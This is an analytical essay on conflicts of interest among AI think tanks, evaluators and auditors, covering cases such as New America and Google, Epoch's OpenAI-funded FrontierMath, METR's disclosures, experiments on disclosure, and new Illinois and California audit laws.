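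The timing makes it less convincing that the donor only chose a nonprofit that already agreed with it, because long-standing agreement wouldn't produce a change just after a grant. But the grant may have let a friendly group hire someone to write down what it already thought. In either case, a regulator who treated the nonprofit's view as independent of the donor's would be misled.

Farrell's *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization About Climate Change* (2016) analyzed 40,785 texts written between 1993 and 2013 by 164 organizations that questioned climate science or policy. Organizations with corporate funding were more likely to have written polarizing material, and the subjects they emphasized over time differed from those of groups without it. This is consistent with funders shaping the groups' agendas, but corporations may instead have funded groups that already wrote that way.

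To study self-censorship, researchers have to ask people about it. In *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022), Egeland and Pelopidas examined the funding of foreign policy think tanks that study nuclear weapons. They interviewed analysts and grant managers, and concluded that money from governments and companies with a stake in nuclear weapons reduced intellectual freedom, both through self-censorship and by filtering out some perspectives altogether. People who feel strongly about the problem may be more willing to give such interviews, so the study is better evidence that self-censorship happens than of how often it does.

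### New America and Google

The clearest allegation of interference by a technology company is from 2017. New America, a Washington think tank, had a team called Open Markets that studied monopolies under Barry Lynn. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999, and Schmidt had chaired its board. In June 2017, the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service, and Lynn published a statement praising the decision. The *New York Times* reported that Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased, and that she soon told Lynn his team had to leave.

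Slaughter denied that Google had influenced the decision. She said Lynn had repeatedly failed to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality, and told him that the split was "in no way based on the content of your work". Google also denied involvement and said it respected the independence of the groups it funds.

The public evidence doesn't establish why Lynn's team had to leave, since Lynn could have been both a difficult colleague and an embarrassment to a donor. The evidence of self-censorship is much stronger. The year before, Slaughter emailed Lynn about a conference he was organizing. She wrote that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and urged him to consider how he was "imperiling funding for others". The think tank's president was already worrying about Google's reaction, so Google didn't need to ask for anything. Outsiders know this only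 because someone gave the emails to a reporter. The team continued its work on Google as a separate organization, the Open Markets Institute.

### Open Philanthropy, RAND and the congressional fellows

In October 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would turn lawmakers' attention to catastrophic risks and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also argued that licensing, a policy popular among people worried about those risks, could protect leading AI companies from competition. Horizon denied steering its fellows toward particular policies.

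That December, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND staff had also helped with President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their most powerful models. RAND defended its independence and said that advising policymakers was part of its purpose.

The payments are well documented, but there is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to recommend. A simpler explanation is that Open Philanthropy repeatedly backed someone who already shared its concerns. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worried about catastrophic technological risks for many years, and in 2019 he had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

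CSET's *Funding Policy* requires staff to disclose outside interests, which are recorded in an internal register and regularly reviewed. Someone with a conflict may have to withdraw from a project. These rules work for an analyst who owns shares in a chip company, but they can't do much about a conflict created by a founding grant, because the whole center would have to withdraw.

Fellowships have a similar problem. Congress has used outside-funded science fellows since the 1970s, and having a fellow who knows how models work is probably better than having none. But if programs with the same donor supply most of the people who can explain AI to a committee, the committee may hear a narrower range of views than it realizes. The committee could check for this by looking at the backgrounds and later jobs of fellows from several programs, without having to prove that anyone gave them instructions.

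Coefficient Giving has since increased its presence in Washington. It hired Caleb Watney from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as its first managing director of public policy.

### A director's stake in Gray Swan

The dispute over the Center for AI Safety concerned its director's personal investment, not a donor. In 2024 the center's political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was a sponsor of SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire outside auditors every year. The director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing and securing AI models. In July 2024 the publication *Pirate Wires* pointed this out and argued that Hendrycks stood to profit from the bill.

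In response, Hendrycks gave up the equity stake but remained an unpaid adviser, and he challenged the venture capitalists opposing SB 1047 to give up their own investments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The conflict was real, because a law requiring audits would probably have created more customers for companies like Gray Swan. That doesn't prove Hendrycks supported the bill for that reason. He had warned about AI risks long before the company existed, and disposing of his shares was a costly way to answer the charge. The challenge to the venture capitalists was also fair. Andreessen Horowitz, a firm with large investments in AI, campaigned against the bill and surely had more at stake than one founder did. But the firm's stake was obvious, while a legislator who met Hendrycks as the head of a safety nonprofit might not have known to ask about a company.

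### OpenAI's coalition and its subpoenas

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, joined in support of a California ballot measure on AI and children after promoting competing measures. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign. The *San Francisco Standard* later reported that some children's groups had agreed to support the resulting coalition without knowing that OpenAI was behind it. OpenAI described its work with Common Sense as a way to give young people stronger protection.

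A list of child-safety groups is persuasive because readers assume that each group examined the proposal independently and had no reason to favor an AI company. If some members didn't know who had organized the list, their names are weaker evidence, even if they would have signed anyway. The policies may well have been good for children, and a company can have honest reasons for wanting a rule that its competitors would also have to follow.

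A few months before the ballot agreement, OpenAI was demanding to know who funded its critics. It was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, a cofounder who opposed its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. One was Encode, which had supported SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had asked for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate opponents.

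OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for this. Encode said Musk was not funding it. Some people inside OpenAI were uncomfortable, including Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment work and wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Kwon had a point about funding, because legislators would have wanted to know if Musk had secretly paid for a supposedly independent campaign against a rival. The Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena, had taken $10 million from Musk in 2015. But finding out who funds a critic doesn't require seeing its correspondence with legislators, and a small nonprofit may spend weeks and a good part of its budget answering lawyers. Other groups have to consider that burden before criticizing OpenAI, so a company can affect the work of policy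 groups it does not fund.

### AVERI and the audits it promotes

Some policy organizations promote rules that would create work for their donors or people close to them. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that wants all frontier developers to undergo outside audits. *Frontier AI Auditing*, on which Brundage was lead author, came out the day AVERI launched.

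AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million by January 2026, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage) names the donors, who include Coefficient, Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. No donor provides a majority of the funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered credits for using their models.

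The AI Underwriting Company has the most direct interest. It insures businesses against AI risks and writes standards for AI. Brundage told Kahn that the company donated because it sees auditing as a valuable way to check compliance with those standards. If laws or large customers began to require audits, its standards would probably become more valuable. Brundage was candid about why the company donated, so readers can take that motive into account, but disclosing the interest doesn't reduce it.

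AVERI's interest is less direct. Brundage says it isn't trying to win large companies as audit customers, although it plans some pilot audits. It also expects to do some of what the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors, using persuasion instead of legal powers. If audits became common, AVERI would have more influence and find it easier to raise money.

Some of AVERI's proposals would be inconvenient for anyone hoping to sell audits. Brundage warns against auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. He also wants an oversight body that could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. A group that cared only about expanding the market would be less likely to propose such a body. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that no full frontier audit existed at the end of 2025. That finding suits AVERI, which was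 founded to bring such audits about, but anyone can challenge it by producing an example.

### Fathom and the market for verification

Fathom, one of AVERI's donors, promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), which governments would license to check AI systems. Fathom (2024) announced that it was starting with $25 million. *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* says that philanthropists fund Fathom and that Fathom takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers, but it doesn't name the philanthropists. Legislators who trust this statement can rule out a direct gift from OpenAI or Anthropic, but they can't tell from it whether a donor has invested in either company or in a business that hopes to become an IVO.

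Fathom backed SB 813, which it calls the first comprehensive independent verification law in the United States, and California's governor has ordered officials to speed up its introduction. Fathom also supports a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would license IVOs nationally. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) praise the bill partly because it "creates a market" for independent oversight. Andrew Freedman is Fathom's chief executive and Gillian Hadfield is a senior adviser, but *Fortune*, which published the article, identified her only as a professor at Johns Hopkins University. California has since appointed Hadfield to a group of AI experts. Under the governor's order, experts are considering where else the state could use independent verification.

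There is no sign that Fathom intends to become an IVO or take a share of IVOs' fees. But it employs a vice president of "AI Assurance Provider Services" and a director of member services, titles that suggest it expects to work with the organizations that would do the verifying. Having more verifiers available would make the law Fathom prefers easier to pass, and the law would give those verifiers customers.

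Fathom also has links to many of the people a legislator might consult for a second opinion. Three of AVERI's five advisers have roles at Fathom: Hadfield, the policy analyst Dean Ball, and Fathom's own president, Bri Treece. Fathom's affiliates include senior figures from RAND, the Center for a New American Security, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Its research network began with centers at RAND and CSIS, according to its launch announcement (2024).

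Fathom also gives money to think tanks. Kindora's *Fathom AI Inc*, a summary of tax data, lists 2025 grants of $1 million to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, $300,000 to the Aspen Institute and $50,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a senior fellow. A $50,000 grant is unlikely to change what a think tank publishes, and serving as an affiliate doesn't commit anyone to supporting IVOs. But a committee that heard from Fathom, AVERI and the foundation should probably not count them as three unconnected witnesses.

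Legislators can examine Fathom's proposal without deciding what motivates it. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom describes a system in which government sets safety outcomes and licensed organizations compete to check whether developers achieve them. If developers chose their own verifiers, this system would encourage them to shop for favorable ratings. That would be much less of a problem if an independent administrator assigned the work. A group's donor list is less informative than which of these arrangements it would support and whether it would still support the law if its allies lost business as a result.

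## What is disclosed about conflicts, and does disclosure help?

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it described the test as a set of new, unpublished math problems that AI models could not have seen in training. It did not mention that OpenAI had paid for them. The next month OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the test. Epoch had reported that earlier models scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On the day of the demonstration, Epoch issued a new version of its FrontierMath paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

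### What people knew about FrontierMath

In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write FrontierMath's problems, under non-disclosure agreements and rules that barred them even from emailing about the questions. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

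Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could see every problem, and every solution except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore run the test on its own models as often as it liked.

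OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Repeated testing gives a developer some advantage even if it keeps that promise. If it tests ten versions of a model that would each solve 25% of 300 such problems on average, luck will move each score by about 2.5 percentage points, and the best will typically score about 29%. A developer that keeps adjusting its model in response to the scores can gain more. Luck of this size can't explain a jump from 2% to 25%, and Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was genuine. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

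Epoch gave two slightly different explanations for keeping quiet about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, first wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented us" from revealing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch later said that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it needed OpenAI's permission only to name the company publicly. Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 demonstration. The later account reflects worse on Epoch, because it means Epoch could have told all the mathematicians about the sponsorship but told only some. Besiroglu admitted the mistake and said Epoch should have refused any agreement that kept contributors uninformed.

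The disclosure came too late for the mathematicians, who had already written the problems by January. Some might have declined if they had known the work was for an AI company. It also came too late for readers who first saw the o3 score without knowing that OpenAI owned the test.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Its funding page now lists its work for OpenAI, but not the fees.

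### What evaluators put in their reports

METR has a short public statement and a longer policy on conflicts of interest. In the statement, it commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing any unmitigated ones in its assessments of companies. This lets METR decide when it has mitigated a conflict well enough not to disclose it. In November 2026 it went further than the statement requires by disclosing a team member's talks with Anthropic about a job, even though a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

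METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) applies the organization's six levels of secrecy to its funding and its relationships with AI labs, as well as to technical secrets. A relationship could therefore be confidential even if readers would want to know about it, though this doesn't show that METR is hiding a donor.

METR's reports contain more about its dealings with developers than about its own people. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication and that METR reworded one point to reveal less about how Anthropic trains its models. It also assesses each of the five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version of its own report. METR judged that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and told the public little more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of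 one. The review marks criticisms that METR dropped or softened after Anthropic sent it more information privately. But the 23-page review does not disclose whether the reviewers own shares in AI companies or have friends at Anthropic.

METR was unusually frank about its conflicts of interest in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to internal models and information. They had no right to approve the report, but each could have withdrawn partway through without anyone announcing it, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgment, for example by making it slower to object to redactions. In some cases, it said, it had left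 out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Few organizations publish disclosures like this about themselves. Readers can learn from it the direction of the pressure, but not how much the pressure changed the findings. An unflattering claim that METR couldn't defend probably didn't belong in the report anyway, but only METR knows how many claims it dropped and how strong they were.

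A disclosure form can also miss a conflict if its questions are too narrow. One question on the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation also currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. As Bak-Coleman points out, METR could answer "No" in November despite the job talks, which it disclosed elsewhere in the same report. The checklist in the *Frontier Risk Report* likewise omits that one contributor, Tom Cunningham, had recently left OpenAI. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

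Bak-Coleman also found a possible conflict involving a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns the stake, a harsh report on OpenAI could please one of Goodfire's shareholders. The forum's rules would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't bar it from doing the work. Cardiologists who write treatment guidelines follow a stricter rule, under which a panelist with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

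### Reading a donor list

Epoch's funding page is the most detailed one described here. It names donors of $70,000 or more and usually gives the exact amount, the month and any purpose attached to the gift. Epoch doesn't add up the gifts by donor, but a reader can. The listed gifts with amounts come to about $50.1 million since 2022, and Coefficient Giving supplied about $47.8 million of that, or 96%. A reader who only counted the ten or so donors might think the funding was well spread.

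This isn't Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income, because Epoch names clients such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI without saying what they paid. Epoch also discloses investing some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It doesn't name the stocks, so readers can't tell whether it owns shares in a company whose models it tests.

METR names its donors but doesn't publish amounts, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation or tell whether one donor promised most of the $71 million it raised in 2026. Apollo Research publishes its funding rules but not the sums it receives. It generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, refuses fees that depend on results, and takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The rules are sensible, but readers still can't tell what share of Apollo's income comes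 from its largest client.

Disclosure varies even more among think tanks. Brookings publishes its donors' names each year, grouped by how much they gave, and often adds a note to an article that discusses a corporate donor. The Cato Institute, which is skeptical of AI regulation, reports what share of its income comes from individuals, foundations and companies but doesn't publish a full list of donors. Fathom, which campaigns for a licensing system, identifies its funders only as philanthropists.

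| Organization | Are donors named? | Are amounts given? | Are dates or purposes given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those giving $70,000 or more | Exact, with few gaps | Usually both |
| METR | Many, but not those behind pooled funds | No | Mostly no |
| Brookings | Yes, apart from anonymous gifts | In ranges | By year |
| Cato Institute | No full list | Shares by type of donor | By year |
| Fathom | No | No | No |

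American law doesn't fill these gaps. Most nonprofits give the tax authorities a list of large donors, but the public copy leaves out the names. Private foundations have to publish the grants they make, so a reader can sometimes reconstruct a think tank's income from their filings. This doesn't work when the money passes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, because the public filing names the charity and not the donor. Epoch marks several of the gifts it received as coming from such accounts and voluntarily names the donors.

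### Who rates think tanks for transparency?

Transparify, which rated think tanks around the world from 2014, awarded up to five stars for financial openness. A think tank that named many donors but gave little or no financial information got two stars. On that scale, METR's page would earn about two stars and Epoch's four or five.

A newer rating comes from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that wants American foreign policy to rely less on the military. In *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout rated nine of 50 leading American foreign policy think tanks as fully transparent about their donors and 23 as partly transparent. The other 18 revealed nothing. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout also built a public database of gifts from foreign governments, the US government and defense contractors. The database wasn't designed to track money from AI developers or philanthropists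 who fund AI safety, so a legislator checking the funding behind a witness on AI law would find only part of the relevant money there.

A high rating means that readers can find out who paid, but donors may still influence the staff. No donor list would have revealed the email in which New America's president worried about offending Google. A secretive organization may also do careful work. Some donors want anonymity because they fear harassment. Libertarian and conservative groups often give this reason, and it is sometimes true. But readers then can't check for a conflict and have to decide how much to trust the organization without that information.

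### What witnesses and lobbyists must declare

The US House of Representatives' "Truth in Testimony" rule requires witnesses from outside government to list federal grants and contracts related to the hearing's subject that they or the organization they represent received in the previous 36 months. They must do the same for money from foreign governments, giving the amount and the country. They must also declare whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director or trustee, of any organization with an interest in the subject.

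The disclosure rule for witnesses was written with government money in mind, and it leaves out most of the conflicts that matter in AI. Witnesses don't have to declare grants from private foundations, or consulting fees from a developer or shares in it. A director of OpenAI would have to disclose the position, but a shareholder with no office there wouldn't have to disclose owning $10 million of its stock.

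The Senate has no equivalent chamber-wide rule, and its committees set their own requirements. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the Senate in September 2026 about the Hugging Face incident. If he had testified to a House committee, he would probably have had to declare METR's money from the UK's AI Security Institute, because it comes from a foreign government. He wouldn't have had to declare the free tokens METR receives from AI developers, even though the hearing concerned one of those developers.

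The European Union's transparency register covers companies, lobbyists, campaign groups and think tanks that try to influence EU policy. Registration is legally voluntary but hard to avoid, because European commissioners and their senior officials meet only registered lobbyists. Companies estimate what they spend on lobbying. Noncommercial organizations declare their total budget and main types of funding, and name anyone who gives more than both €10,000 and 10% of the budget.

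The 10% threshold lets organizations leave large funders unnamed. A think tank with a budget of €10 million need not name a company that gives it €900,000. If eleven AI investors funded its whole budget in equal shares, it wouldn't have to name any of them. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2024 that some organizations could avoid disclosing any of their funding by declaring that they represented only their own interests or those of their members. Registrants also write their own entries, and the register's small staff can check only some of them. The staff can remove an organization that misleads them but can't fine it.

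### The coin jar experiment

All these rules assume that readers who learn about a conflict will discount the advice by about the right amount, and that advisers who disclose one will behave at least as well as before. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both assumptions with students and jars of coins.

Some students were estimators, who had to guess the value of the coins in each of six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Others were advisers, who could look closely and then send the estimator a suggested value. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in only one of these conflicted groups learned how their adviser was paid.

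| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average guess | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| Rewards high guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| Rewards high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only a further $2.67, so their guesses ended up $1.33 higher than those of estimators who didn't know. Their average guess was close to the jars' average value of about $18, but only by coincidence, because students in all the groups tended to guess low and the inflated advice offset this. With disclosure, individual guesses were less accurate, estimators earned less money and advisers earned more than when the conflict stayed secret.

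Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate. Disclosure may also give advisers moral license to exaggerate, because once they have warned listeners, they can feel that the listeners are responsible for being careful. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that support both explanations. It also reports that seeing the biased advice next to advice from someone without the conflict helped listeners.

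The students in the coin experiment would probably never meet again, whereas professional evaluators publish reports under their own names. METR, for example, would suffer if someone caught it inflating a finding. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. Reputation reduced the bias, but only when nobody disclosed the conflict. If that result carries over to evaluators, mandatory disclosure could make reputation less effective at keeping them honest.

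The effect of disclosure on bias can depend on professional norms. Sah (2019) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* that disclosing a conflict reduced bias when advisers believed their profession put clients first, and increased it when they believed everyone looked after themselves. This is mildly encouraging for evaluators who see their job as protecting the public, but less so for a new consultancy that treats evaluation as just another commercial service.

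### Do readers adjust?

Disclosure may not change even expert readers' judgment of a paper. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this on 1,480 papers submitted to a medical journal (*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, 2019). They showed the authors' conflict of interest statements to some reviewers but not others. Reviewers who saw the statements gave an average rating of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70, a difference small enough to be chance. The reviewers may have rightly judged the methods on their merits, but the Cochrane review of drug trials found that good methods don't rule out a sponsor's influence.

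Other experiments found that disclosure helped. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. A person who knows that an adviser is lying can ignore the advice. In medicine the bias is more often unintentional, and a doctor with a conflict may give good advice most of the time. AI evaluation resembles medicine in this respect. A legislator who reads that an evaluator depends on a developer for access still doesn't know whether to treat "low risk" as "moderate risk" or accept it as stated.

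Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments which found that people who learned of an adviser's interest could feel obliged to help the adviser get paid, or awkward about seeming to accuse the adviser of bias. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, or when people could decide in private. A legislative committee could easily reproduce both conditions by having its own staff write a note on each witness's interests and give it to members before the hearing.

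Organizations that disclose more may also look worse than those that disclose less. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, found that advisers who gave good advice could still lose trust when they had to disclose a conflict. Similarly, when Gyges argued that METR wasn't independent of Anthropic, much of the evidence came from METR's own account of its staff's social ties, though Gyges also praised METR for its candor. If readers penalize organizations only for the conflicts they admit, evaluators have an incentive to admit fewer. This is a good argument for requiring the same disclosures from everyone.

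### When advisers can avoid the conflict

The advisers in the coin experiment couldn't refuse the payment that gave them a conflict, but Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein later ran experiments in which some advisers could. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict* describes one where advisers chose between an arrangement that paid them only if the client did well and a more lucrative one in which they gained at the client's expense. Most took the lucrative arrangement when nobody would learn of their choice, but far fewer did when they had to disclose it, apparently because they wanted to be able to declare that they had no conflict.

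I think the best argument for disclosure rules in AI is that they give evaluators a reason to avoid or end conflicts of interest they would otherwise have to report. An evaluator can sell its shares in a developer, turn down a consulting contract or refuse gifts from a developer's employees, as METR now does. The rules can therefore work even if no legislator reads the disclosures.

But an evaluator can't get rid of every conflict. Anyone who tests an unreleased model needs the developer's permission, and disclosing this repeatedly won't change it. The results from the coin jars are more relevant to conflicts of this kind, and the remedy has to be a change in who controls access or a second opinion from someone in a different position. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) likewise argues for policies that resolve conflicts rather than merely reveal them.

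### What a useful disclosure contains

The line in FrontierMath thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark" was true, but one reader on LessWrong pointed out that it didn't clearly mean OpenAI had paid. A useful disclosure is specific enough for a reader to judge how strong the pressure on the evaluator was and what result it favored. The examples below are invented.

| Item | Too vague | Useful |
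|---|---|---|
| Share of income | "We receive some industry support." | The developer supplied 12% of our income last year, plus free model use worth $2 million. |
| Who chose the evaluator | "We carried out this work independently." | The developer chose us without inviting other bids. It set the topics and we chose the tests. |
| Rights over the text | "The developer saw a draft." | The developer could remove non-public information and delay publication by 30 days. It could not block the report. |
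| Redactions | "We have omitted some details." | The developer removed four passages on training methods. Our second conclusion depends on one of them. |
| Equity | "Staff follow our conflict policy." | No one on the team, and no one's spouse, owns shares in the developer or a competitor. A donor who supplies 30% of our income owns shares in both. |
| Other services sold | "We work with many companies." | We also sell the developer consulting worth twice the fee for this evaluation. |
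| Jobs and personal ties | "No one on the team works for the developer." | One member left the developer two years ago. Another turned down a job there during the evaluation. |
| Access to the test | "The test questions are private." | The developer has seen 250 of the 300 answers. Its competitors have seen none. |

The percentage of an organization's income that comes from a developer matters more than the dollar amount. A payment of $500,000 is 1% of the income of an organization that takes in $50 million a year, but half the income of one that takes in $1 million. The percentage should cover several years, because a developer that pays nothing this year may have paid for most of last year's work. It should also include any contract under negotiation.

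Think tanks would need a slightly different version. Nobody gives them access to a model, but a reader would want to know whether a donor proposed the subject, saw a draft, or owns part of a company that the recommended law would affect. The statement should appear in the report itself, because someone who downloads a policy paper is unlikely to look up the think tank's funding page, which may have changed since the paper came out.

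## What do laws and standards require of AI auditors?

Evaluators and think tanks mostly decide what to disclose about their conflicts of interest. In 2028, Illinois will begin requiring some of these disclosures from auditors of the largest AI developers. California has also passed two laws on AI auditors, Connecticut has created a pilot program, and six companies have promised the White House that they will submit to outside audits. Nearly all these laws and commitments call for independence, but the meaning of the term varies among them.

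### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to add a yearly outside audit. The Act's audit rule applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

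From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document the company writes and publishes to explain how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. An auditor can report that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, but a company that sets its danger threshold too high and then follows it could still pass. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should also compare the company's public claims with its internal records.

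The Act has two rules on independence. Neither the company nor the auditor may have "a financial interest in the other party", and the company can't make the auditor's pay depend on the results. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. The term can't include an ordinary audit fee, because the Act allows fees. It could mean only ownership, or it could also cover a large consulting contract.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no sufficiently detailed ones for frontier AI at the end of 2025. Auditors must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an ordinary audit firm could probably qualify by bringing in a few specialists.

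The Act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may limit note-taking and copying, and may require auditors to read documents on its premises. The Act doesn't expressly mention testing models or interviewing staff. It protects employees in safety roles who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues, but it doesn't include auditors among those recipients. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees may want legal protection before speaking frankly to an auditor.

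The audit report must list the people who worked on it, their conflicts of interest and the information they reviewed. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a description of the kind of material it removed and why. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may make the same redactions in their copy. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

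A company that fails to have an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. The Act has no penalty for careless auditors, and it doesn't require any agency to license auditors or repeat a sample of their work. It also doesn't stop a company from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked. The state will charge each large developer a share of the cost of running the law, so it will already be collecting money from all of them, as a pooled fund would. But each developer will still choose and pay its own auditor.

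### California's two laws

California enacted two related laws on September 9, 2026. Neither requires a developer to be audited. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, described them as a first step toward future auditing requirements.

California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary test of what a model can do would usually fall outside the definition.

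AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules of these laws. An auditor must turn down work if it has a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that could reasonably be expected to affect its objectivity, though a reasonable fee doesn't count by itself. The auditor can't judge a system it helped design or operate for the client. During an audit, the people working on it can't discuss employment with the client. The auditor also can't assign anyone who worked for the client in the past 12 months and had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit.

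Earlier drafts went further and barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version drops this rule, so an auditor could begin job talks with a client days after giving it a lenient report. The rule addressed a real problem, since credit analysts inflated their ratings of the companies they later joined. But it might also have led some experts to refuse to audit any company they could imagine working for, which would be a problem in a field this small.

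Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Those rules are long and strict, so this isn't necessarily a loophole. But the profession developed them mainly for financial work, and an accountancy board may struggle to judge whether someone tested an AI safeguard properly.

Auditors must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. They give the report to the client, though, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The state agency in charge of the register can investigate complaints, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. It has no duty to check auditors' work unless someone complains.

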